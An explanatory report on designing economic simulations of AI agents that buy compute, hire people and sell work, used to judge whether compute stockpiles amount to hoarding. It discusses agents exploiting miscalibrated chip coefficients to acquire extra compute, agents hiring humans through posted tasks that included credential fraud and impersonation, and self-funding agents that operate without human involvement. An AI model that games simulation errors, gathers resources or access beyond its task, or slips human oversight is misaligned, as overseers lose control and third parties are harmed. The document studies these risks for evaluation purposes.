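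A simulation should therefore check payment and identity separately, because an agent with a funded wallet can pay but may still fail the identity check. If the simulation has only a single "can pay" gate, adding x402 removes the identity check along with the need for a card.

The builder also has to decide what happens when a refused agent applies again. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing a provider's identity check. If the simulation draws a new result at every attempt, an agent that applies ten times has an 89% chance of passing at least once. A real provider would probably refuse the same application again, so the simulation should draw the result once for each combination of identity and provider, and keep it until the agent submits something new.

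### Why nobody can store an hour of compute

For most commodities, storage ties the price for later delivery to today's price. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel, and storing a barrel for three months costs $2 including interest. If buyers offered $80 for delivery in three months, traders could buy oil now, store it and sell it forward for an almost certain profit of $8 a barrel. Their trades would soon move prices enough to eliminate that profit.

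Compute can't be stored, since an unused hour is lost. If an hour costs $3.00 today and $4.00 for delivery in January, nobody can profit by buying an hour now and holding it to sell then. The usual formula, today's price plus the cost of storage and interest, therefore gives no upper limit on the futures price.

Electricity has the same problem, and both the CFTC and *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) use it as a precedent. Xing draws on a model of electricity prices in which the gap between futures and spot prices depends on how variable and lopsided demand is. Electricity spot prices have at times exceeded 100 times their normal level and then quickly fallen back. Xing expects similar spikes in a mature market for AI tokens, the pieces of text that models process and sell. This forecast rests on an analogy, so it is suitable as a stress test but not as the normal case.

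Prepaying for compute is not a substitute for storing it. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a good that loses value as newer chips arrive, and the claim may fail if the provider fails. The simulation therefore needs to record the provider, chip type and dates of use for each batch of hours. For example, an agent with a balance of 450 hours may have 150 that expire tonight and 300 that it can't use until spring, so it couldn't use any of them for new orders that came in tomorrow.

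### What compute futures add

On 11 August 2026 CME Group, a large US derivatives exchange operator, announced two futures contracts on Silicon Data's rental indices, one for the H100 and one for the B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about what one GPU supplies in an average month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price changes the contract's value by $7.30. Monthly contracts run up to 36 months ahead. CME planned to start trading on 5 October, subject to CFTC review.

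Trading did not start. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reported that on 21 September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex" issues. A company announcement, *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), said the contracts were still under review in early December and the review period now ran to 8 January 2027. The company runs the technology for a competing market, which listed futures on Compute Desk's indices on the day of the announcement.

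In the United States, the prediction-market company Kalshi also preceded CME. In July, it launched CFTC-regulated contracts on the rental prices of the B200, the H200 and the older A100, according to *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (Smalera, 2026). The contracts settle on Ornn's index.

CME's contracts would settle in cash. If the agent bought one at $3.00 and the index ended the month at $4.00, it would receive $730 before fees, but it would still have to find a provider with available chips. The graph's arrow for a future therefore runs from money to money. If it ran from money to compute, the agent could get compute during any shortage by buying futures.

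The builder could also take expected prices from futures, but the CFTC's concerns apply here too. Most compute, by value, is sold in private deals, and the regulator asks how to stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own posted rate. A futures curve is best treated as one more estimate, particularly while few people trade the futures.

### From a GPU-hour to an hour's worth of work

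Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so a simulation with more than one type needs a way to compare them. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a standard compute unit that CME and Silicon Data proposed in May 2026. One unit is an H100 running for an hour on 16-bit numbers, and preset coefficients convert time on other chips into these units.

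CME nevertheless plans separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* explains that an hour on one cannot substitute for an hour on the other, and gives Silicon Data's prices as $2.77 for the H100 and $5.86 for the B200, about 2.1 times as much. The B200 is cheaper for a job that it finishes three times as fast but more expensive for one that it finishes only one and a half times as fast, so no single coefficient is right for both jobs.

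Coefficients also tend to come from datasheets, which describe nominal capacity, the work a chip could do under ideal conditions. Li and colleagues call what the customer gets "deliverable compute". It falls short of nominal capacity when chips lose time exchanging data with one another, slow down from heat, break, or sit in a machine shared with other customers. A provider may also claim more capacity than it has.

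Li and colleagues compared values projected from datasheets with their own calibrated values. The two differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200 and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X, and by about 31% in the other direction for two Chinese chips, the Ascend 910B and the Muxi C500. These exact gaps need independent confirmation, because the team works for a company and is proposing its own unit, and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated values from datasheets. Still, it is easy to believe that datasheets are a poor guide.

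An error in a coefficient can give an agent compute it didn't pay for. If the simulation credits an MI300X with the higher of its two values and the lower one is correct, an agent that rents it gets 74% more work than it should. A capable agent may well discover this and rent as many of these chips as it can, which would look in the log like a sudden drive to acquire compute. The safest design treats each type of chip as a separate resource with its own measured rate for converting hours into job attempts.

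Ignoring idle time leads to a similar mistake. The machines at the site Li and colleagues studied had a nominal capacity of 59.5 units, or 42,840 unit-hours over a 720-hour month, but the site billed for about 33,000. A simulation that treats all of a provider's nominal capacity as hours for sale would put too many hours on the market.

### A worked arrow

The running example keeps its simple arrow for buying compute, but a builder can test its results against a version that includes more of the real frictions. The probabilities below are illustrative. A real study would have to estimate them for its own date and type of buyer.

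| Field | Simple arrow | Arrow with frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $2.70 (25% of runs), $3.00 (60%) or $3.50 (15%) |
| Capacity | No limit | 192 GPU-hours a day, one node of eight chips |
| Delay | Three days | Three days |
| Sold out | Never | 10% of days, in spells that last ten days on average |
| Identity check | Already passed | 20% chance of refusal, drawn once per provider |

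The average price is still $3.00, and the low and high values roughly match the two October measures. The simulation draws the price once at the start of each run because real prices move slowly. The transaction index that EconoTimes cites fell 1.8% in a week and rose 4.6% over 30 days. If the simulation drew a new price every morning, the agent could wait for a $2.70 day and stock up, which would give it a reason to hoard that real buyers rarely have.

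At these prices, the agent breaks even at an acceptance rate between 7.5% and 9.7%. The example's two cases, 5% and 10%, fall outside that range, so the choice of price doesn't change whether the agent breaks even in either case.

The capacity limit helps a reviewer estimate when the accumulation began. An agent that uses 150 hours a day and can buy 192 adds at most 42 spare hours a day, so it would need at least eleven days of buying at the limit to accumulate 450. If the log shows a faster rise, the agent must have been using less than 150 hours a day, and the reviewer should find out why it had less work.

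Sold-out days should come in spells, as they did in early 2026. Suppose 10% of days are sold out. If each day is independent, the chance that three given days in a row are all sold out is 0.1%, but if spells last ten days on average, it is about 8%. The agent therefore has little reason to keep three days' worth of compute unless sold-out days come in spells.

The value of the reserve then depends on when the hours expire. At 10% acceptance, 450 hours cost $1,350 and earn $1,620 if the agent uses them during a spell. If the hours expire unused when no spell comes, the agent loses the $1,350, so the reserve is worth buying only if the chance of a spell is above 83%. Only about a third of thirty-day runs contain one. If the hours stay valid, the agent can use them up at the end of the run instead of buying new ones, so the reserve costs almost nothing.

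## Setting the rate at which compute and money become labor

The agent's 450 unused GPU-hours are useful only if it can turn them into finished work. If each attempt takes half a GPU-hour, the agent can make 900 attempts, which would yield an average of 45 accepted jobs at a 5% acceptance rate or 90 at 10%. A real study would have to measure the compute used per attempt. It would also have to model hiring people as a separate conversion, because their costs, delays and failures differ from a model's.

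### From GPU-hours to tokens

Reading a prompt is fast because a chip handles many tokens at once. Writing an answer is slower because each token depends on the ones before it. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, therefore count the two separately:

```
GPU-seconds per request =
    (input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed) / utilization
```

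Utilization is the share of chip time that a provider can fill without making users wait too long. Pyltsov and Zeng put it at 98% for agents. They model Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on H100 chips. Their assumptions imply a reading speed of roughly 3,500 tokens a second per chip. In the coding traffic they use to represent agents, requests have 114 input tokens for every output token.

Suppose the model writes 500 tokens a second, an invented figure. A step that reads 11,400 tokens and writes 100 then takes about 3.5 seconds of chip time, so half a GPU-hour covers about 510 steps. At $3.00 per GPU-hour, a million tokens costs $0.26. Pyltsov and Zeng use posted prices for this model of $0.40 to $3.00. An agent that runs the model on its own chip must keep the chip busy to beat the lowest of those prices, because a chip that is idle half the time costs $0.51 per million tokens.

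Agents resend much of the same text at every step, and a provider can cache its earlier processing of that text. In the coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyzes, cached input made up 90% of the tokens at low thinking effort but 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. With the same share of cached input, the step above would need about an eighth of the chip time. But the cache takes up memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that tests with single, fixed-length requests do not capture the strain that long conversations put on a chip's memory.

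Because caching matters so much, a builder should measure GPU-hours per attempt by running typical jobs. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, does something similar when it replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The builder should also date the measurement, because the amount of agent work each unit of compute supports can change quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

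A single price per token can misrank the costs of two tasks. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that which task costs more can depend on the ratio of output to input prices. For example, suppose one task reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000, while another reads 20,000 and writes 10,000. The first task costs more than the second when the price of an output token is five times that of an input token, but less when it is twenty times.

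### Energy and chip time in a token's price

Pyltsov and Zeng also derive a token's price from the resources it uses. They multiply the energy by the local electricity price and the chip time by its scarcity value, which is what one more second would be worth to a customer who would otherwise go without. They add the two amounts and divide by the number of tokens.

In a simulation of three data centers, a million conversation tokens cost $0.007 at the busiest hour when there were enough chips, and nearly all of that cost was energy. When 60% of the chips at one site failed, the price rose to $0.40. The grid and the events are a toy example, so the size of the jump is only illustrative.

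The $0.007 figure excludes the cost of buying the chips, which Pyltsov and Zeng say dominates the economics of data centers. Using it as the normal price would make AI labor almost free in the simulation. Rental prices normally cover both the chips and their power, so a simulation that charges the agent rent should not add an energy bill.

### From attempts to completed tasks

If attempts are independent and the agent retries until one succeeds, the average cost of a completed task is:

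```
cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success
```

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same idea to compare language models with human experts. In the running example, an attempt costs $1.50, so an accepted job costs $30 at 5% acceptance and $15 at 10%. The customer checks each attempt for free. If the agent had to pay a reviewer $18 an hour to spend ten minutes on each attempt, an accepted job would cost $45 at 10% acceptance, and two thirds of that would go to the reviewer.

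Checking can dominate the cost of longer tasks too. An essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If such a task takes a person ten hours at $60 an hour, and the 3% covers one attempt, an attempt costs $18. Checking each attempt for an hour at the same wage adds $60. A completed task takes two attempts on average, so it costs $156, or 26% of the human price, and only $36 of that pays for the model.

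The builder shouldn't apply the same 3% rate to much longer tasks. If a model completes a task half the time and has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it will complete a task five times as long only about once in 32 attempts. At $90 an attempt, each completed task costs $2,880 on average before any checking, while a person would charge $3,000.

Retries help less when the same jobs fail every time. If a model can always do half the jobs and never do the other half, three attempts per job still complete only 50% of them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would complete 87.5% on average. Epoch AI notes that earlier models could not do some tasks, no matter how much compute they used while working. The simulation should therefore draw once per job whether the model can do it at all, then draw the result of each attempt.

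The chance of success also depends on how much the agent thinks and how the task is described. For one bug in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the model succeeded 47% of the time with the original description and low thinking effort, 99% of the time with more thinking, and almost always with a structured description. An agent that uses extra compute for thinking may therefore need less compute in total, so a reviewer should compare compute use per completed task.

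Reviewers make mistakes as well. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, and the reviewer passes every success but also one failure in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the reviewer passes ten good results and nine bad ones. A simulation that counts everything the reviewer passes as completed work would record nearly twice the agent's real output.

Published costs per task may also leave out the cost of failures. *WorkFactory* (2026), for instance, averages the token costs of each task's trials and then averages over tasks, but it excludes trials that stopped with an error and tasks with no completed trial. An agent would also pay for the tokens used in those trials.

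### Why token prices and task prices can diverge

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a task cheaper, because a model may use more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses data from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed over time. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices. The main estimates use models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

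The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a set of difficult science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. On software repairs, the benchmark closest to paid work, it fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the newest models were larger and generated more text while reasoning.

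Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of individual models fell by about 7% a year, while the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). This second fall came entirely from more capable models arriving at similar prices, and the price at constant capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's other ways of handling errors and suspect benchmarks give annual falls between about 29% and 59%.

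Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task rose or fell. Three versions of the calculation, covering different months, give a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and the interval around each estimate includes zero. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months, so Zhu could not detect any change in a model's own token use. The first version of the paper, from August, reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in November.

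Other estimates show much steeper falls. In a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the cost of running one set of evaluations fell about 73-fold a year. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's report, so they cannot be used to test its result.

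Part of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is limited to the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can rise because models take on larger tasks, even if they use no more compute relative to what a human would charge. For the data-analysis business, the useful figure is how the cost of the same kind of job changes over time.

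In a thirty-day simulation, the builder can usually hold this cost constant. Over a year, algorithmic improvement would give the agent an innocent reason to save compute for later. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold annual fall in cost to better algorithms. At that pace, the agent could get roughly 10% more work from an hour of compute by waiting a month to use it, provided the hour didn't expire.

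### Hiring people

Hiring a person through an online platform costs more than the wage. For years, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, charged 20% on top of each payment, or 40% for tasks that needed ten or more workers. Fees change, so a builder should use the platform's fee schedule for the simulated date. The agent also has to wait for someone to take the job and then check the result.

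Suppose a job takes two hours at $18 an hour, the platform's fee is 20%, each check costs $4.50, and 80% of submissions pass. The platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it to the worker only when the agent accepts the work. A completed job then costs $36 in pay, $7.20 in fees and about $5.60 in checks, or about $48.80 in total. If each submission takes two days, the average wait for accepted work is two and a half days. Escrow puts most of the cost of failed work on the worker, whereas an agent using AI labor pays for every failed attempt.

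AI agents can hire people on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency once they complete a job, such as making a delivery, taking photographs or attending an event. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes reports rates of $5 to $500 an hour.

It is much less clear how many people an agent could actually hire there. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes. A $40 post-office pickup attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. According to the founder's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which is four cents per user. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in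 two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). These accounts mostly describe the site's first weeks, so a builder can't use them to estimate a going wage or a completion rate.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analyzed 303 tasks on the site and found that 99 of them (32.7%) came through channels that let software post tasks directly. People can write such software too, so the figure does not measure how many tasks an AI agent chose to post. The tasks included credential fraud and identity impersonation. An agent may therefore be able to turn money into access by hiring someone, and the conversion graph needs that route if the simulation allows hiring.

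### Tasks that compute cannot replace

Collecting a package requires human labor, however many GPU-hours are available. So do tasks that a law or contract requires a particular person to perform, such as signing as a witness or passing an identity check.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a site where AI agents choose and pay workers, but explains that no legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person. A realistic simulation should therefore let an agent hire only when a specified person or company is legally responsible for the contract and any unpaid wages.

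A shortage of human labor can make compute pile up. In the running example, if a person must spend ten minutes checking each attempt, one reviewer can check 48 attempts in an eight-hour day. Those attempts use only 24 GPU-hours, so a stock of 450 GPU-hours would last almost 19 days. If the agent didn't have to wait for the reviewer, it could use the same stock in three days.

### How easily one input replaces another

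The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a business that wants the cheapest mix increases its compute per worker by about σ percent. Economists often use a production function, a formula for output from given inputs, in which σ stays constant:

```
output = [ γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))
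```

K is compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows the output when γ is 0.5 and labor stays at one unit.

| Compute | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A hundredfold increase in compute nearly doubles output when σ is 0.5 and raises it thirtyfold when σ is 2. When σ is zero, the scarcer input sets the limit, as in the rule for jobs that need both half a GPU-hour and a reviewer's time. At the other extreme, compute and labor substitute for each other at a constant rate, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) assumes for AI and labor.

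The supply of human labor may limit output even when AI can do most of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives this limit for research when σ is below 1. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and compute is unlimited, output can reach at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the people could produce alone. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times for a σ of 0.5 and close to 10 times for a σ near zero. When σ is near zero, the gain comes from people spending all their time on the remaining tenth of the tasks.

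### What the estimates support

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Their alternative estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

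The estimates differ because the two versions define the research input differently. The baseline counts raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. The alternative counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The labs still didn't shift toward labor, which suggests researchers could not replace the experiments.

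Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. If the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. The alternative has weaker data, because they had no series for research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every lab and year. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the alternative estimate badly wrong.

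*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A single σ for all compute can hide a shortage of any one of these.

Estimates for other kinds of work are no easier to use. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates a σ between tasks of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64, so the data fit both easy and difficult substitution. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7, but that estimate is for traditional capital such as machinery. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that an economy-wide figure may reveal little about how a single firm can substitute AI for workers.

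### Choosing a fixed rate or a production function

A fixed rate is adequate when AI can do the whole job and the agent stays within the spending range the builder has tested. The running example meets these conditions, since each attempt takes half a GPU-hour and needs no human help. A fixed rate also works for hiring a person to do a whole job at an agreed price.

When extra spending on a single task improves the result, the builder needs a curve showing the score reached at each level of spending. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes each agent and each person this way. An agent may gain a lot from its first dollar of compute and almost nothing from its hundredth, while a person may need $50 to produce anything but then keep improving.

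The builder needs a production function when compute and people contribute to the same output and the agent can change the mix, especially if its compute may grow much faster than its supply of workers. Since the evidence does not settle σ, the builder should run the simulation with at least one value below 1 and one above, such as 0.5 and 2. If an agent with one unit of labor goes from four units of compute to 100, its output rises by 24% when σ is 0.5, but to more than 13 times its original level when σ is 2. The same compute purchases could therefore look like hoarding in the first run and ordinary investment in the second.

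## Setting what labor and compute can earn

The agent may have no way to sell its 450 unused GPU-hours, so their value depends mostly on what it can earn by using them.

### Why compute rarely has a sale price

Many agents buy tokens from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of renting chips. They do this through an API, the interface a program uses to send requests to a model, and the vendor ties each purchase to an account. As a result, according to *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent can't transfer its quota to another agent, split a subscription among the helpers it delegates work to, or spend a prepaid balance with a different vendor.

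They propose a digital currency as a remedy. Each coin is a claim on a reserve of collateral, and its value follows an index of API prices. Like compute futures, the currency exchanges money for money, so it wouldn't let an agent cash in its credits.

Whether someone who rents a chip can sublet it depends on the contract. Providers often forbid subletting, and a renter who is allowed to sublet can still be responsible for what the new user does on the machine. Someone who owns a chip doesn't need a provider's permission to rent it out.

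The simulation should therefore store a transfer rule with each batch of compute hours. API credits can't be exchanged for money, rented hours can be sold only if the contract allows it, and hours on owned chips can be sold through a hosting marketplace. An agent could still sell what its credits produce, such as by answering another agent's prompts for a fee. The builder should model that as a job with a buyer and a price, and check whether the vendor's terms forbid it.

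### Hosting, mining and selling work

A host offers a machine to strangers through a marketplace such as Akash. Its revenue depends on how much of the time somebody rents the machine:

```
hosting revenue per GPU-hour =
    rental price × share of hours rented × (1 − marketplace fee)
```

In October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour. If a host rents out 70% of its hours and pays a 20% fee, both illustrative figures, it receives $1.53 per GPU-hour. An agent that rents the chip for $3.00 an hour and re-rents it on these terms would lose about half its money. An owner is in a better position because the chip's running costs are mainly electricity and upkeep. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs up to 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner must also recover the chip's price before the chip becomes obsolete.

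A renter could try to sign a long contract at a low price and sublet by the hour at a higher one. With a one-year contract at $2.35, an hourly price of $3.00 and the same 20% fee, the renter would have to rent out 98% of the hours to break even. The trade becomes attractive if hourly prices jump after the renter signs, which gives providers a reason to forbid subletting.

Cryptocurrency miners compete to add records to a blockchain, and each receives new coins roughly in proportion to its share of the network's computing power:

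```
mining revenue per GPU-hour =
    GPU's share of the network's power × coins issued per hour × coin price
```

Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that GPUs can't compete with. Ethereum, once the main coin for GPU miners, ended mining in September 2022. That left GPU miners with smaller coins, and the reward per machine shrinks as more machines join.

The rental price roughly caps what mining can earn. If mining paid more than rent, providers would mine with their chips instead of renting them out, until the extra machines pushed the reward back down. A renter's loop factor should therefore not stay above 1 for long. For example, if mining earned 15 cents per GPU-hour and rent were $3.00, the loop factor would be 0.05. The 15 cents is an invented figure, which a builder should replace with the reward for the simulated chip and date.

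Mining could still set a minimum value for hours that are about to expire, because it needs no customers or seller's account. An agent with 450 spare hours could turn them into $67.50 if the provider allowed mining, but many cloud providers restrict or forbid it.

| Route | Revenue per GPU-hour | Costs | Entry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | $1.53 | Rent, or power and upkeep for an owner | Right to sublet, control of the machine, host's account |
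| Mining | $0.15 | Rent, or power and upkeep for an owner | Wallet, provider's permission |
| Selling work | $1.80 at 5% acceptance, $3.60 at 10% | Compute for every attempt, including failures | Seller's account, identity check, customers |

All the figures are illustrative and already include marketplace fees. At these rates, selling work at 10% acceptance is the only route that covers a rent of $3.00, so rented compute can't be profitable in a simulation without customers.

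### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that could pay for their own operation and keep running without human involvement. Such an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating costs:

```
E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

C_inf is the cost of running the model. C_tool covers external tools and paid APIs, C_cloud covers servers and storage, and C_tx covers cryptocurrency transaction fees. C_retry is what the agent wastes on failures and repeated attempts. The definitions overlap, since a call to a paid language model could count under either C_inf or C_tool. The builder therefore has to assign each bill to only one term.

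The condition treats revenue as a single number. For an agent that sells jobs, the builder can split it up:

```
min(A, D) × q × v × (1 − φ) ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

A is the number of attempts the agent can make in a day, and D is the number the market has room for. The probability that a customer accepts an attempt is q, the price of an accepted job is v, and the platform's fee is φ. If the costs on the right already cover failed attempts, C_retry should include only other waste, such as calls that crash, so that failed attempts aren't counted twice.

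Limited demand matters most when some costs are fixed. Suppose the data-analysis business also pays $9 a day for a small server. At 10% acceptance and 300 attempts a day, it earns $540, spends $459 and keeps $81 as profit. If customers offer enough work for only 30 attempts, the business earns $54 and spends $54 with the same agent. The acceptance rate it needs to break even rises from 8.5% to 10%.

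Payment delay requires a separate condition, because an agent with a healthy margin can run out of cash before its customers pay:

```
opening cash ≥ daily costs × days until the first payment
```

If the marketplace pays after ten days, the business needs $4,590 to run at full capacity until then. Suppose it starts with $1,000 and no compute, and compute hours arrive as soon as it orders them. It can run at full capacity for two days and then has to stop, or it can make about 60 attempts a day and stay solvent until the first payment. If the agent built up a balance of $4,590 to cover the ten days, a reviewer would have no reason to call it hoarding.

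### A worked case from freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from animation and architecture to data analysis. Human experts compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects they accept. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from freelancers on Upwork and had an average price of $632.60 and a median of $200.

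When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest on the leaderboard. The Decoder gave the figure as 16.1% in its coverage.

These results allow a rough break-even calculation. The table assumes that clients pay the average price for accepted work and nothing for the rest, and that the platform keeps 10%, as in the running example. The last column shows the most an agent could spend on each project and still break even.

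| Agent | Automation rate | Average revenue per project attempted | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | $14 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $36 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $47 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $90 | $150 |

Every agent in the table would lose money if it spent up to its cap, and Fable 5 would lose the most, about $60 per project. Actual spending was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose caps that most projects would not reach. Fable 5 breaks even if it spends an average of $90 per project. An agent that can find only projects worth $200 would have to spend less than $28 on each to make a profit.

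Fable 5 could also go broke even if it makes money on average. Suppose it spends $80 per project, so it makes an average of about $10. With $1,000 it can attempt 12 projects, and it has a 13% chance of failing all of them.

The calculation probably favors the agents in other ways. The benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client, and it gives agents every project, whereas a freelancer has to compete for each one. Agents may also need a GPU for some tasks. The Center for AI Safety supplied one for up to 24 hours, and the spending cap may not include that cost.

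A working agent could, however, choose its jobs. Scale Labs found that successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. If an agent could find $200 projects that it completes half the time, it would earn $90 per attempt, as much as Fable 5 earns across the whole range at the average price.

To choose well, the agent would have to know which of its results are good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that inspected each project's files and decided whether a client would accept them. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts passed 6.25%. If an agent delivered everything such a judge passed, experts would reject at least 65% of its deliveries, and a seller with that record may soon lose its account.

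### How benchmarks count costs

The automation rate doesn't account for what the agent spent. The benchmark also measures dollars earned, which is the sum of the original prices of the projects the agent completed, so it's revenue before costs.

Its cost-savings measure does count the agent's spending, but it can be positive even when the agent loses money, because a failed project counts as a saving of zero, whatever the agent spent on it. Suppose an agent spends $50 on each $200 project and succeeds one time in ten. It saves 75% on the projects it completes, so its average saving is 7.5%. But it earns an average of only $20 per attempt, for a net loss of $30. The measure suits a client who can discard failures at no cost, but it can't serve as an agent's profit margin.

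A builder can't use a partial score as the acceptance probability, because a customer who needs a complete job may pay nothing for part of one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on tasks from Epoch AI staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

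These tasks may still be easier than running a real business, because somebody else has already found the client, agreed on the brief and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean full automation.

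### Shops run by agents

An agent that runs a shop has to make more of the pricing decisions itself. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

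Claudius had to pay an hourly fee when Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic does not mention any charge for running the model. The shop's accounts therefore show whether Claudius could buy and sell goods at a profit when someone else paid for its compute.

The shop did better after Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, Anthropic employees who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

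The second phase also shows why inference costs matter. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". A shop that paid for its own tokens would have paid for those conversations. Anthropic again doesn't report inference costs, so the shop's profits don't show whether it could have supported itself.

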